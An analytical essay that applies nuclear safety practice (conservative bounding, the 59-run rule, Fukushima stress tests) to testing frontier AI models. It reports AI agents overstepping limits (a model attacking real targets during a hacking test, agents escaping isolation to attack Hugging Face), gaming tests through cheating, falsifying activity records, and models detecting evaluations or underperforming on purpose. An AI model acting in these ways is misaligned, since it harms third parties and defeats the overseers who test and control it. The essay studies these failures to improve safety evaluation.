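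AI companies already list the dangers of frontier models by class. A capability threshold for biological weapons, for example, covers any known weapon and any route to it. Anthropic could strengthen its protections without predicting a particular plot, but its classes did not include persuasion. Very broad classes are also hard to act on. Stelling and colleagues found that for loss of control, most frameworks described open research questions rather than safeguards.

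The remaining option is to keep adding to the list. Collman and colleagues describe how oil companies distinguish known risks, which someone has documented and either accepted or planned for, from unknown ones. After an accident or near miss, investigators try to move any risk that had been missed into the known group. Lee and colleagues similarly recommend that AI developers revise the safety case whenever testing or use reveals a new ability or failure.

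Companies have tried this on frontier models too, and it changes their conclusions. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers, for example, led the company to a more pessimistic assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, but only after eleven months. Stelling and colleagues warn that some AI disasters could be irreversible, leaving nobody a chance to learn from the first one. Lee and colleagues note that a supplier may also update its model without telling the businesses that build on it, so a hospital could be maintaining a list of hazards for a model it no longer uses.

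## Worst-case bounds or best estimates in capability tests

After listing a danger, testers have to decide how pessimistic to be about it. In conservative bounding, they choose assumptions so harsh that the truth should be no worse than the result. In best estimate plus uncertainty, they calculate the most realistic result and add an explicit statistical allowance for error. American reactor owners had to use conservative bounding from 1974 and have been able to choose either method since 1988, so they have long experience with the drawbacks of each.

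### The 2,200-degree limit

When a reactor loses its coolant, the metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, heat up. If they get hot enough, they react with steam and turn brittle. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* limits the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200 °F, or about 1,200 °C. The temperature is calculated because engineers can't break the largest pipe of a working power station to measure it. Whether a plant passes therefore depends on the model its engineers use.

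Appendix K of the original rule contained instructions for that model. Engineers had to assume, for instance, that the reactor had been running at 102 per cent of its licensed power, to allow for instrument error (NRC, 1999). They also had to choose the distribution of power across the core that gave the most severe calculated consequences (Code of Federal Regulations). An owner may now assume less than 102 per cent, but only after showing that the lower figure still covers instrument error.

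In 1974, engineers knew too little about these accidents to do much better. Over the next ten years, the NRC, the nuclear industry and foreign researchers spent more than $1.5 billion studying them, according to a draft staff paper that Minners (1985) reviewed in *Proposed Revision to the ECCS Rule and Draft Regulatory Guide*. In simulated accidents at LOFT, a small test reactor in Idaho, temperatures were more than 600 °F lower than Appendix K predicted.

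### What the pessimism cost and what it hid

Because the calculated temperatures were too high, some owners had to limit their reactors' power or run them less efficiently. The NRC's staff thought that lifting these restrictions would be worth several hundred million dollars a year in extra electricity. They also thought it might improve safety, because an owner with more freedom over where the core produced its heat could reduce the neutron bombardment that makes the steel wall of the reactor vessel more likely to crack. The Federal Register (1988), which published the amended rule, added that the old calculations could lead to worse cooling systems and operating procedures, because they did not describe what would actually happen in an accident.

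The pessimistic assumptions also hid an error in the opposite direction. Appendix K allowed engineers to use a formula for how quickly heat passes from the cladding to the water, and research showed that it overstated the cooling under some conditions. By itself, this error made a plant look safer than it was, but the other assumptions were pessimistic enough to outweigh it, so the NRC let owners keep using the formula in models it had already approved. If an owner changed such a model in a way that lowered the calculated temperature by 50 °F or more, they could no longer use the formula under the conditions where it overstated the cooling.

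The 1988 amendment let owners use a realistic model instead of Appendix K. They had to compare the model with experiments, estimate its uncertainty, and show a "high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits. Warren Minners, a branch chief at the NRC, supported the change but had called the treatment of uncertainty in the 1985 draft a "fatal flaw", because the draft did not specify how cautious owners had to be. The final rule still gave no number for the required probability, but the NRC explained separately that it would accept an estimate of the 95th percentile, the temperature that 95 per cent of possible outcomes stay below.

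One member of the public objected that there was nothing wrong with large margins and that the NRC was changing the rule only to save money. The NRC replied that a margin should shrink as uncertainty does, and that owners could spend the money better on other safety improvements. This is a good answer if the regulator has measured the margin, as the NRC had (600 °F), but not if it merely suspects that its assumptions are too harsh.

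Neither method helps if the limit itself is wrong. In *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), the NRC proposed new limits because researchers had found other ways cladding can become brittle.

### The 59-run rule

The temperature a realistic model predicts depends on inputs such as the size of the break and the delay before the pumps start. Engineers choose a plausible range for each input, draw values at random and run the model. They want the 95th percentile of the predicted temperatures, but each run takes a lot of computing, so they cannot run every combination.

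Fortunately, they need only 59 runs. One random run has a 0.95 chance of landing below the 95th percentile. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them land below it is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each run:

0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051  
0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

The chance that 59 runs all miss the hottest 5 per cent of outcomes is below 5 per cent. Engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the hottest of the 59 is at least as hot as the 95th percentile. The plant passes if that run stays below 2,200 °F. The calculation works for any number of uncertain inputs and any shape of distribution. An engineer who prefers to use the second-hottest run, because the hottest may be a freak result, needs 93 runs.

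In *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification*, Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026) used the rule to study breaks three to eight inches wide, with 46 uncertain inputs. When only the low-pressure emergency pumps were available, the smallest breaks produced the highest temperatures, so an analyst who assumed that the largest break was the worst would have picked the wrong case. Low-pressure pumps cannot push water into the reactor until its pressure has dropped, and a small break lets the pressure out slowly.

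In a second set of runs with only those pumps, the temperature exceeded the study's limit in about one case in six, weighted by likelihood. The limit was 600 °C, half the usual figure, because the model was too coarse to show local hot spots. But a plant would be left with only those pumps in 0.12 per cent of such accidents. Across all the pump combinations, the plant stayed within the limit with a probability of 99.98 per cent. The one-in-six figure assumes the worst about the pumps, while the 99.98 per cent is a best estimate. Most nuclear analysts who use realistic models combine the two approaches by modelling the physics realistically but assuming that some safety equipment has failed.

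### Assuming the worst about a model

Conservative bounding of an AI model's capabilities starts with strong elicitation on a version of the model without its safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required testers to at least train the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often before drawing any conclusions.

Testers can also set an upper limit on an ability that is hard to measure by testing one that is easier to measure. Anthropic could rule out both of its thresholds for automated AI research if a model was unable to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that can't do those tasks surely can't replace a researcher. Once models pass the easier test, the company has to measure the harder ability directly.

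The next precaution is a buffer, which allows for improvement after the test. Anthropic normally tested a model again once it had improved as much as if the company had quadrupled its training. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could require a new test after a smaller improvement. The policy also allowed for improvements that outsiders might make to a stolen or customised model in the months after testing, although Anthropic said these gains were very difficult to estimate.

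The last precaution is to treat a model as over the threshold unless testers can show otherwise. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had not established that the model could give novices serious help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it activated its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had anticipated in its policy that a model might remain in this uncertain state for "a substantial period".

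Under this rule, a company can't benefit from testing badly, because the safeguards apply even if it doesn't know whether its model has crossed the threshold. But the rule treats a model that has probably crossed the threshold the same as one that has a 2 per cent chance of having crossed it, and an outsider who sees only the decision can't tell which case applies.

Strong elicitation can also be dangerous. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and lacked the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment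 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, it paused its riskiest hacking tests. By the time it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) in October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of its work. The tighter controls make the tests safer but may also make them less like a real attack, which would make the results less reliable as an upper bound.

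### Estimating what a model can do

A tester using the best-estimate method reports the model's success rate with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation. Nine successes in 43 runs is a rate of 21 per cent, but with so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends from about 10 to 36 per cent. If AISI repeated the exercise under the same conditions, a rate of 15 or 30 per cent would not be surprising.

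When a model never succeeds, the 59-run rule gives the upper end of the range. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent has a 0.95 probability of failing each trial, and a probability of just under 0.05 of failing 59 in a row. A tester who sees 59 failures and no successes can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 5 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below some lower value r takes the smallest number of trials n for which (1 − r)ⁿ is at most 0.05, which is about 3/r when r is small.

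| Trials, all without success | Upper bound on the success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If testers try 59 times to get past a model's safeguards and fail every time, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is below about 5 per cent. That bound is adequate for some purposes but too high for others. At a success rate of 5 per cent, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 99 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a success. Automated tests can reach that number fairly cheaply, but trials in which a specialist spends a day with the model cannot.

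Uplift trials face the same problem on a smaller scale, because they need human volunteers. Suppose four of 20 novices complete a laboratory task without the model, and ten of another 20 complete it with the model's help. The best estimate is that the model raises the success rate by 30 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 58 points, so the model may have made hardly any difference or may have almost quadrupled the success rate. With 200 people in each group and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 21 and 39 points.

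The nuclear version of the method compares the upper end of such a range with the limit, and an AI company could do the same. If the company would accept a rise of at most 40 points, the model would fail on the small trial and pass on the large one, although both produced the same best estimate. The company would then have a reason to pay for the larger trial. It would be at least as cautious about uncertainty as under the rule for doubtful cases, but outsiders could see how much caution it had applied, and more evidence would reduce that caution.

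A best estimate also needs a forecast, since people will find better ways to use the model after its release. Anthropic's policy called for informal predictions of how much elicitation would improve before the next tests and how the model would then score. If a model solves 20 per cent of the tasks today, and testers expect later techniques to add 5 to 25 percentage points, they should compare the upper estimate, 45 per cent, with the threshold. The EU code's safety margin has the same purpose, but neither the code nor Anthropic's policy fixed a confidence level like the NRC's 95 per cent.

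### Unrepresentative tasks, weak elicitation and cheating

All these calculations assume that the trials are a random sample of the cases that matter. For a reactor, engineers can write down a range for each input and sample from it. Nobody has a list of everything an attacker might ask a model to do, so testers use the tasks they have. If attackers' tasks are easier for the model than the test tasks, or different in other ways, 59 failed trials do not bound the attackers' success rate.

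The trials may not be independent either. Suppose a tester runs ten tasks six times each, and the model either always succeeds at a task or always fails. The 60 results then contain only as much information as ten, and the upper bound is 26 per cent rather than 5. For the same reason, a tester can't reach a bound of 1 in 1,000 by asking the model one question 3,000 times.

A record of no successes also reflects only the effort that went into the test. A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts has a 55 per cent chance of failing 59 times in a row. But an attacker who can recognise a correct answer, and who lets the model try 300 times, has a 95 per cent chance of getting one. Both results are accurate, but the second is closer to what a patient attacker would experience.

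Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. AISI has caught models cheating in its capability tests, and it treats its counts of cheating as a minimum because its monitor may miss some cases. In one hacking test, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. Counting answers obtained by cheating as successes overstates the skill the test was meant to measure, though the cheating may reveal another skill that is just as worrying.

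Since 1988, the NRC has required reactor owners who find errors in a cooling model to add up the sizes of the errors, regardless of direction, and to report within 30 days if the total exceeds 50 °F. An error that raises the calculated temperature by 40 °F and another that lowers it by 40 °F count as 80 °F, even though the net result has not changed. The NRC's reason was that a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model. If an AI company found that cheating had raised a test score by ten points and weak prompting had lowered it by ten, the errors would cancel out, but the company would have as much reason to doubt the score.

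### Models that recognise tests

An AI model, unlike a pump, may behave differently because it is being inspected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how a model chooses to behave. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the same figure.

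A share that high leaves little data on how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. If testers ran such a model 1,000 times and it never misbehaved, only about 40 of those runs would be relevant, and 40 clean runs bound the rate of misbehaviour at 7 per cent. Even that bound is optimistic, because the 40 runs are not a random sample. In them, either something about the task stopped the model from becoming suspicious, or the model kept its suspicion out of its written reasoning.

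A model can, however, consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would, in which case its awareness does not distort the results. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, tried to find out from Anthropic's published assessment how far this is true of Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's automated audits, 43 per cent of the transcripts contained signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice, compared with 36 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the influence made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43 per cent figure to calculate an allowance for error.

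The effect does not always make the model look better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. This advice is a form of conservative bounding, and the original incident supports it, because the model had been wrong about whether its targets were real.

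These findings concern how a model behaves, whereas a capability test measures what it can do. A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the result only if the model then underperforms. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's research by the law firm CMS, reports that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to. Neither statistical method corrects for this. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the performance the model shows, and a fixed buffer is enough only if the model underperforms by less than the buffer allows for.

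### How far early tests fall short

Buffers would be easier to set if developers knew how much their tests usually miss. Anthropic retested its models after six months of better elicitation because it could not measure the improvement directly.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence about the size of the gap. It surveys techniques applied to a model after its main training, such as better prompts and access to tools. Most of them improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. Anthropic's first policy aimed for a sixfold margin, so by these figures one good technique that the testers had overlooked could use up most of the margin, and an excellent one could exceed it several times over.

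The comparison is rough because the survey covered ordinary benchmarks, not dangerous tasks. Testers also now use many of the techniques that were new in 2023, so their tests leave less capability undetected. The survey still suggests that a buffer of a few tens of per cent would be too small, and that developers should measure the gap for each new model by repeating old tests with newer techniques.

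The NRC could relax Appendix K because researchers had compared its predictions with simulated accidents, including those at LOFT, and found a large margin. AI developers could make a similar comparison by publishing a forecast with each test and later reporting how much more capability users and outside testers had elicited from the model. They would gradually learn whether their buffers were too large or too small. Until they do, they have less reason than the NRC had to give up pessimistic assumptions.

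### False alarms and missed dangers

How cautious a tester should be also depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A false alarm leads a company to put unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model. Filters may refuse legitimate questions from biologists, the company spends money on security it could have used elsewhere, and staff may take the next alarm less seriously. If testers miss a dangerous capability, the model could help someone kill thousands of people.

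Some invented figures show how the balance shifts. Suppose that stronger safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $100 billion of damage if the model really is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds:

$50 million ÷ $100 billion = 1 in 2,000

Few sets of capability tests can show that the chance is lower than that, so it makes sense to apply safeguards of this kind whenever the company can't rule out the danger. If the only adequate response is a pause that costs $5 billion, the break-even chance rises to 1 in 20. A company might then reasonably want a best estimate before it acts, and should pay for the larger trials that make one possible. The calculation also helps explain why a single rule for doubtful cases is harder to keep when the required response is more expensive.

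Minners pointed out in 1985 that the savings from a less pessimistic rule would go to electricity customers and not to the plants' owners, so the owners had no incentive to propose it. He recommended that the NRC take the initiative. AI developers do have an incentive to be less pessimistic, because a false alarm mostly harms the developer, while a missed danger would mostly harm the public. A developer that replaces a worst-case bound with a best estimate therefore has an interest in the result, and needs an outsider to check the tasks, the elicitation and the allowance for error more than a reactor owner does.

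## Fukushima, cliff edges and events beyond the design basis

An event can exceed a safety margin, however carefully engineers choose it. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami more than twice as high as the seawalls struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan. Three reactor cores melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Regulators had approved the plant's design basis, and its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had been doing probabilistic studies since the early 1990s. Neither the design basis nor the studies prevented the accident, although TEPCO's engineers had calculated a wave of about the same height three years earlier.

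### From 3.1 metres to 15.7

When TEPCO applied for its permits, Japan had no guideline on tsunamis. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* explains that the designers used the highest wave on record, which had reached a nearby port after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. The IAEA's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, points out that by the time TEPCO applied, earthquakes of about magnitude 9 had struck both Chile and Alaska, in similar geological settings. The designers nevertheless assumed a maximum of about magnitude 8 off Japan, because local records contained nothing larger.

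| Date | Tsunami height | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | 3.1 m | Highest recorded wave nearby |
| 2002–2009 | 5.4–6.1 m | Engineers' standard method, which assumed no major tsunami source directly offshore |
| 2008 | Up to 15.7 m | Trial calculation with a major earthquake off Fukushima |
| 11 March 2011 | 14–15 m | Height the largest wave reached on land |

The trial calculation followed a 2002 warning from a government earthquake research body that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along the offshore trench, including off Fukushima, and cause a tsunami. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) uses court records to reconstruct how the company responded. By December 2007, its civil engineers had decided that they had to take the warning into account to meet new government guidelines. The following spring, the calculation estimated a wave of up to 15.7 metres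 at a site where the main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. The engineers began to study seawalls and an offshore breakwater.

Their managers were unconvinced. One later told prosecutors that he felt "a strong sense of discomfort" with the figure and thought it unrealistic to build for such a wave. On 31 July 2008, a senior executive decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, and to keep the old assumption until the society answered. The head of the tsunami group saw this as a way to gain time. By TEPCO's account, it made the request in June 2009, and the study was still unfinished when the tsunami struck.

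TEPCO describes the calculation as hypothetical, because there was no agreed model of the earthquake that would cause the wave. It also notes that the real earthquake was much larger than the one in the warning. Both points are fair and were reasons to study the danger further, but they did not justify relying on the lower figure in the meantime. The IAEA found that TEPCO took no interim measures in response to the higher estimate and that the regulator did not require it to act promptly. Under the rule for doubtful cases in Anthropic's older policy, TEPCO would have had to protect the plant against the larger wave until it could rule that wave out.

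### One flood and thirteen generators

The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The three operating reactors shut down, and the emergency diesel generators started as planned. Although the ground shook harder than the designers had estimated, the IAEA found no sign of notable damage to safety equipment and credited the generous earthquake margins. However, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) raised the possibility that the shaking had caused a small coolant leak in Unit 1, which nobody could inspect.

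The seawalls, built for a wave of 5.5 metres, stopped the first wave. About ten minutes later, a second one went over them and flooded the ground around Units 1 to 4 to a depth of 1.5 to 5.5 metres.

The plant had 13 emergency diesel generators. Ten needed seawater for cooling, and the tsunami wrecked the seawater pumps. The other three were air-cooled, but the switchgear for two of them was in a basement that flooded. Only one generator, at Unit 6, still supplied power.

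The water also reached the batteries of Units 1, 2 and 4, so their operators could no longer read the water levels in the reactors. The flood was a common cause of failure for the first three levels of defence in depth. The fourth level, which was meant to limit a severe accident, depended on some of the same power and instruments.

The equipment still working at each reactor determined how long it avoided fuel damage. In Unit 1, the fuel was damaged within about five hours. Unit 3 had battery power for about two days, and its core began to melt after about 43 hours. At Unit 2, a steam-driven pump designed to run for at least four hours ran for about 68 hours without electrical power, and the core began to melt after about 76 hours. The surviving generator supplied Units 5 and 6, and operators brought both to a safe shutdown.

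### What a probabilistic analysis would have shown

An analyst in 2008 would not have needed a precise forecast to see the danger. Suppose the toy plant from the earlier sections stood on this coast, with both of its generators in a basement. If the earthquake warning is right, a wave high enough to flood the basement comes once in 1,000 years, but the analyst thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the warning is right. The estimated frequency of the flood is then:

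1/1,000 × 1/4 = 1 in 4,000 per year

The earthquake would probably have cut the grid connection already, so such a flood would almost certainly lead to core damage. Floods would therefore damage the core more than 20 times as often as the small leak, which does so about once in 90,000 years, and would put the plant well over the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year. If moving one generator and its switchgear uphill allowed the core to survive nine floods out of ten, the frequency of core damage from floods would fall to 1 in 40,000 per year.

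TEPCO had some of what such an analysis needed. In 2006, it reported on a trial of a new probabilistic method for tsunamis, using its Fukushima sites as the example. But its risk studies of the plant considered one reactor at a time, which was normal practice then, and made optimistic assumptions about what operators could do in an emergency. They also left out flooding and any long loss of power. There had been warnings of this gap. A leaking pipe flooded a room with emergency power equipment at Unit 1 in 1991, and a storm flooded two French reactors in 1999.

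The National Diet of Japan's commission found that Japan's regulator had told plant owners they did not need to consider a complete loss of AC power, because the probability was small and other measures were in place. The regulator then asked the owners to write the justification for this position. The commission also found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that Fukushima Daiichi could lose all power if a tsunami reached the level of the site.

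A good PRA would therefore probably have ranked tsunamis at or near the top of the plant's risks. It might still not have prevented the accident, because managers who put off acting on a calculated tsunami height of 15.7 metres could have done the same with a calculated frequency. They had no rule for what to do while an alarming estimate was in doubt, and no regulator required one.

### Planning past the design basis

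After the accident, the IAEA strengthened its requirements for "design extension conditions". These are accidents beyond the design basis that designers must still consider, such as a complete loss of AC power or a melted core. Designers may use best-estimate assumptions here instead of the pessimistic ones they use for design-basis accidents. They have to show that any release of radioactive material would stay within acceptable limits, even if the plant is ruined.

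The IAEA also requires designers to avoid cliff-edge effects, which it defines as abrupt changes from one plant condition to a severely abnormal one after a small change in a parameter or input. At Fukushima, a wave that stopped just below the main buildings would have left far more equipment working than one that entered them.

European regulators looked for such cliff edges in the stress tests of 2011 and 2012. They told plant owners to assume that the lines of defence failed one after another, however unlikely that was. The owners had to report where the plant's condition would suddenly get worse, how much time the staff would have to respond, and what they could still do. The tests therefore described how each plant would fail rather than giving it a pass-or-fail verdict.

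The heights in the IAEA and Diet reports are enough for a rough version of this test at Fukushima.

| Height of the water | What the plant would probably lose | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5.5 m | Nothing important | All safety equipment |
| Between about 6 and 10 m | Seawater pumps, and with them the ten water-cooled generators | Three air-cooled generators, switchgear and batteries |
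| Well above 10 m | Most switchgear, and the batteries of several units | One generator and a few steam-driven pumps |

An analyst could fill in this table without knowing how likely each wave was. The table shows a serious loss at about 6 metres and a much worse one above 10 metres, where a raised generator or a watertight door would have been most useful.

The NRC ordered American plant owners to prepare for events beyond the design basis in 2012 and turned the order into a regulation in 2019. Owners must be able to keep the core cool and the containment intact when a plant loses its AC power and its normal access to cooling water. They rely first on installed equipment, then on portable pumps and generators kept at the site, and finally on supplies from elsewhere. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC had introduced measures against large fires and explosions, and the regulation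 includes these too. The National Diet of Japan's commission thought these measures might have prevented the Fukushima accident if Japan had adopted them.

The regulation is weaker than the NRC's staff had proposed. The staff wanted owners to protect the portable equipment against floods and earthquakes as severe as the latest estimates, but a majority of the commissioners removed this general requirement and left the matter to plant-by-plant decisions.

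Portable equipment also has to work in the conditions that follow the accident, and somebody has to work out beforehand how to connect it in time. At Unit 1, workers prepared to pump water in with fire engines, but the pressure inside the reactor was too high. The valves that could have lowered the pressure needed electricity and compressed air, which the plant had lost. The first water went in about 12 hours after the tsunami, hours after the core had melted.

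### Claude Mythos Preview and a jump past the trend

A capability threshold can have a cliff edge too, because the harm may rise steeply if the next model is somewhat more capable or if one safeguard fails.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about 15 benchmarks and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known software flaws. The 90 per cent confidence interval ran from three to 13 months. If a company had set its safety margin at six months of expected progress, this release would have exceeded it.

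Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than in a typical period of 2025. Part of the increase may have come from extra spending, as Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. In curl, one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

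The jump was also easy to miss. An early version of the model was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and some observers concluded from those results that it was nothing special. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several older benchmarks could not show the difference because both models already scored close to the maximum.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. In one of these, according to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three attempts out of ten, while every other model had failed all ten. Ten attempts are too few to prove a sudden jump, since a model that succeeds a tenth of the time has about a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. But there is reason to expect steep changes in such tasks, because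 a model must complete every step. A model that completes each step of a ten-step attack with a probability of 80 per cent completes the whole attack 11 per cent of the time. Raising that probability to 90 per cent more than triples the success rate, to 35 per cent.

The blogger foxphilip calls this kind of change a "dangerous threshold effect" in *5 Takes on Mythos*. With these figures, the change is a steep slope rather than a cliff, and a company that tests often enough could anticipate it.

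Anthropic dealt with the danger by limiting who could use the model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the arrangement, called Project Glasswing, as a differential access programme for a few major technology companies, which could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. This is closer to moving the generators uphill than to building a higher wall, because the repairs still help if the model leaks or a competitor releases an equally capable one. The approach works for hacking because people can repair software, but no comparable repair would make people immune to an unknown biological weapon.

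### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

Three months later, a different kind of barrier failed while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through a test of hacking skills. OpenAI was supposed to keep the agents isolated from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared service. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

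The agents looked independent until the shared service connected them, much as Fukushima's generators did until their basements flooded. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past a barrier. If 1,200 agents are isolated, about one gets through on average. If they can share what they learn, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and then all 1,200 can follow. The average number that get through rises from about one to about 840, although no agent has become more capable.

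TEPCO's analysts studied one reactor at a time, and most capability tests likewise measure one agent or one small team. Wijk and colleagues found that agents working together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone. A test of a single agent would have underestimated what the group could do, no matter how well the testers elicited that agent's abilities.

Some of the instruments failed as well. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the activity records that the investigators checked. The attack lasted from 11 July until 12 July, when many of the runs ended for reasons the investigators do not know. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that often made mistakes. Their data lacked a small part of the agents' activity, and their investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs.

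Stronger barriers may not be enough to contain AI agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that groups of agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers expect similar incidents even with better security controls.

Amodei judged that a group of agents with similar motives, but more capable than the one in the incident, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also wants every leading developer to act as if the incident had happened to it. Japan's plant owners had the same opportunity to learn from an event elsewhere after the French flood of 1999.

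METR similarly wants companies to systematically track cases in which agents act against their users' intentions, escape from test environments or fake results, and it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It has documented 44 such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. One of the investigators of the July attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack might be the last major warning.

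### A stress test past the threshold

An AI company could turn Amodei's question into a stress test. The company would assume that a model is more capable than its tests showed, or that a safeguard has failed, and work out how much protection would be left. As in the European tests, nobody would have to estimate how likely the failure was.

In the invented example from the section on the combined view, 20 groups a year attempt a catastrophe that takes five steps, and the company accepts one extra catastrophe in 1,000 years. The table shows, for three combinations of model and safeguards from that example, what happens if the model's true success rate is five percentage points higher at each step, and what happens if one bypass spreads to all 20 groups.

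| Success rate at each step | Safeguards | Extra catastrophes as planned | Model more capable than tested | Bypass spreads to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | None | 1 in about 1,000 years | 1 in 210 years | No change |
| 22% | Stop 90% of groups | 1 in about 1,000 years | 1 in 350 years | 1 in 100 years |
| 35% | Stop 99% of groups | 1 in about 1,000 years | 1 in 490 years | 1 in 10 years |

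The stress test distinguishes between the three models, but a capability threshold or a risk threshold does not, because all three meet the limit. An error in measuring capability makes the risk between two and five times higher, which is serious but fairly gradual. A shared bypass has no effect on the first model but makes the third a hundred times as dangerous. The more a company relies on its safeguards to meet the limit, the larger the jump in risk if they fail.

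How long the failure lasts also matters. Suppose a bypass for the third model spreads to all 20 groups, and the company closes it within ten days. At a rate of one catastrophe in ten years, those ten days add a risk of about 1 in 350. If the bypass stays open for 11 months, as the one in Anthropic's classifiers did, the added risk is almost 1 in 10. If someone steals the weights or the company publishes them, the company can never close it. These figures assume the risk is spread evenly over time. A quick response would do less good if attackers could get all the help they needed in one afternoon.

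A realistic stress test would need several such assumptions. The company might suppose that its main filter is off, that agents can communicate, that its activity records are unreliable, or that a model is as far ahead of the trend as Mythos Preview was. For each assumption, staff would report which protections still worked, how soon anyone would notice, and who had the authority to shut the model down. They should then combine the assumptions, because at Fukushima one wave both cut the power and disabled the instruments.

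The EU's code of practice partly addresses cliff edges by requiring a safety margin. But a margin only moves the limit, as a higher seawall would have done at Fukushima. A company can have a large margin and still not know what would happen if a model exceeded it.

### The missing pumps

One objection to copying the nuclear reforms is that AI has no equivalent of a portable pump. A reactor core needs water whatever caused the damage, so owners can buy the right equipment without knowing which accident will happen. A dangerous model could contribute to a cyberattack, an epidemic or its own escape, and no single piece of equipment would help with all three.

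The objection is only partly right. As long as a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off, cancel its access to other systems or replace it with a weaker version. Each of these measures could help with many different failures, but like the fire engines at Unit 1, they need preparation. Staff have to know who may give the order, and the means of shutting the model down must not depend on a system that the agents can reach. Customers such as hospitals may also need a substitute, or the company will hesitate to act. These measures are of little use if nobody notices the problem in time, and the July agents kept going for days.

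The objection is much stronger once the weights have been published or stolen, because the developer can no longer switch off every copy. The remaining protection corresponds to the fifth level of defence in depth, the emergency response outside the plant. For AI, this includes software repairs, disease surveillance and vaccines. Governments and other companies would have to provide most of it, and vaccines in particular take time. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights should therefore assume from the first day that every safeguard built into the model will fail, and judge the release by the risk that remains.

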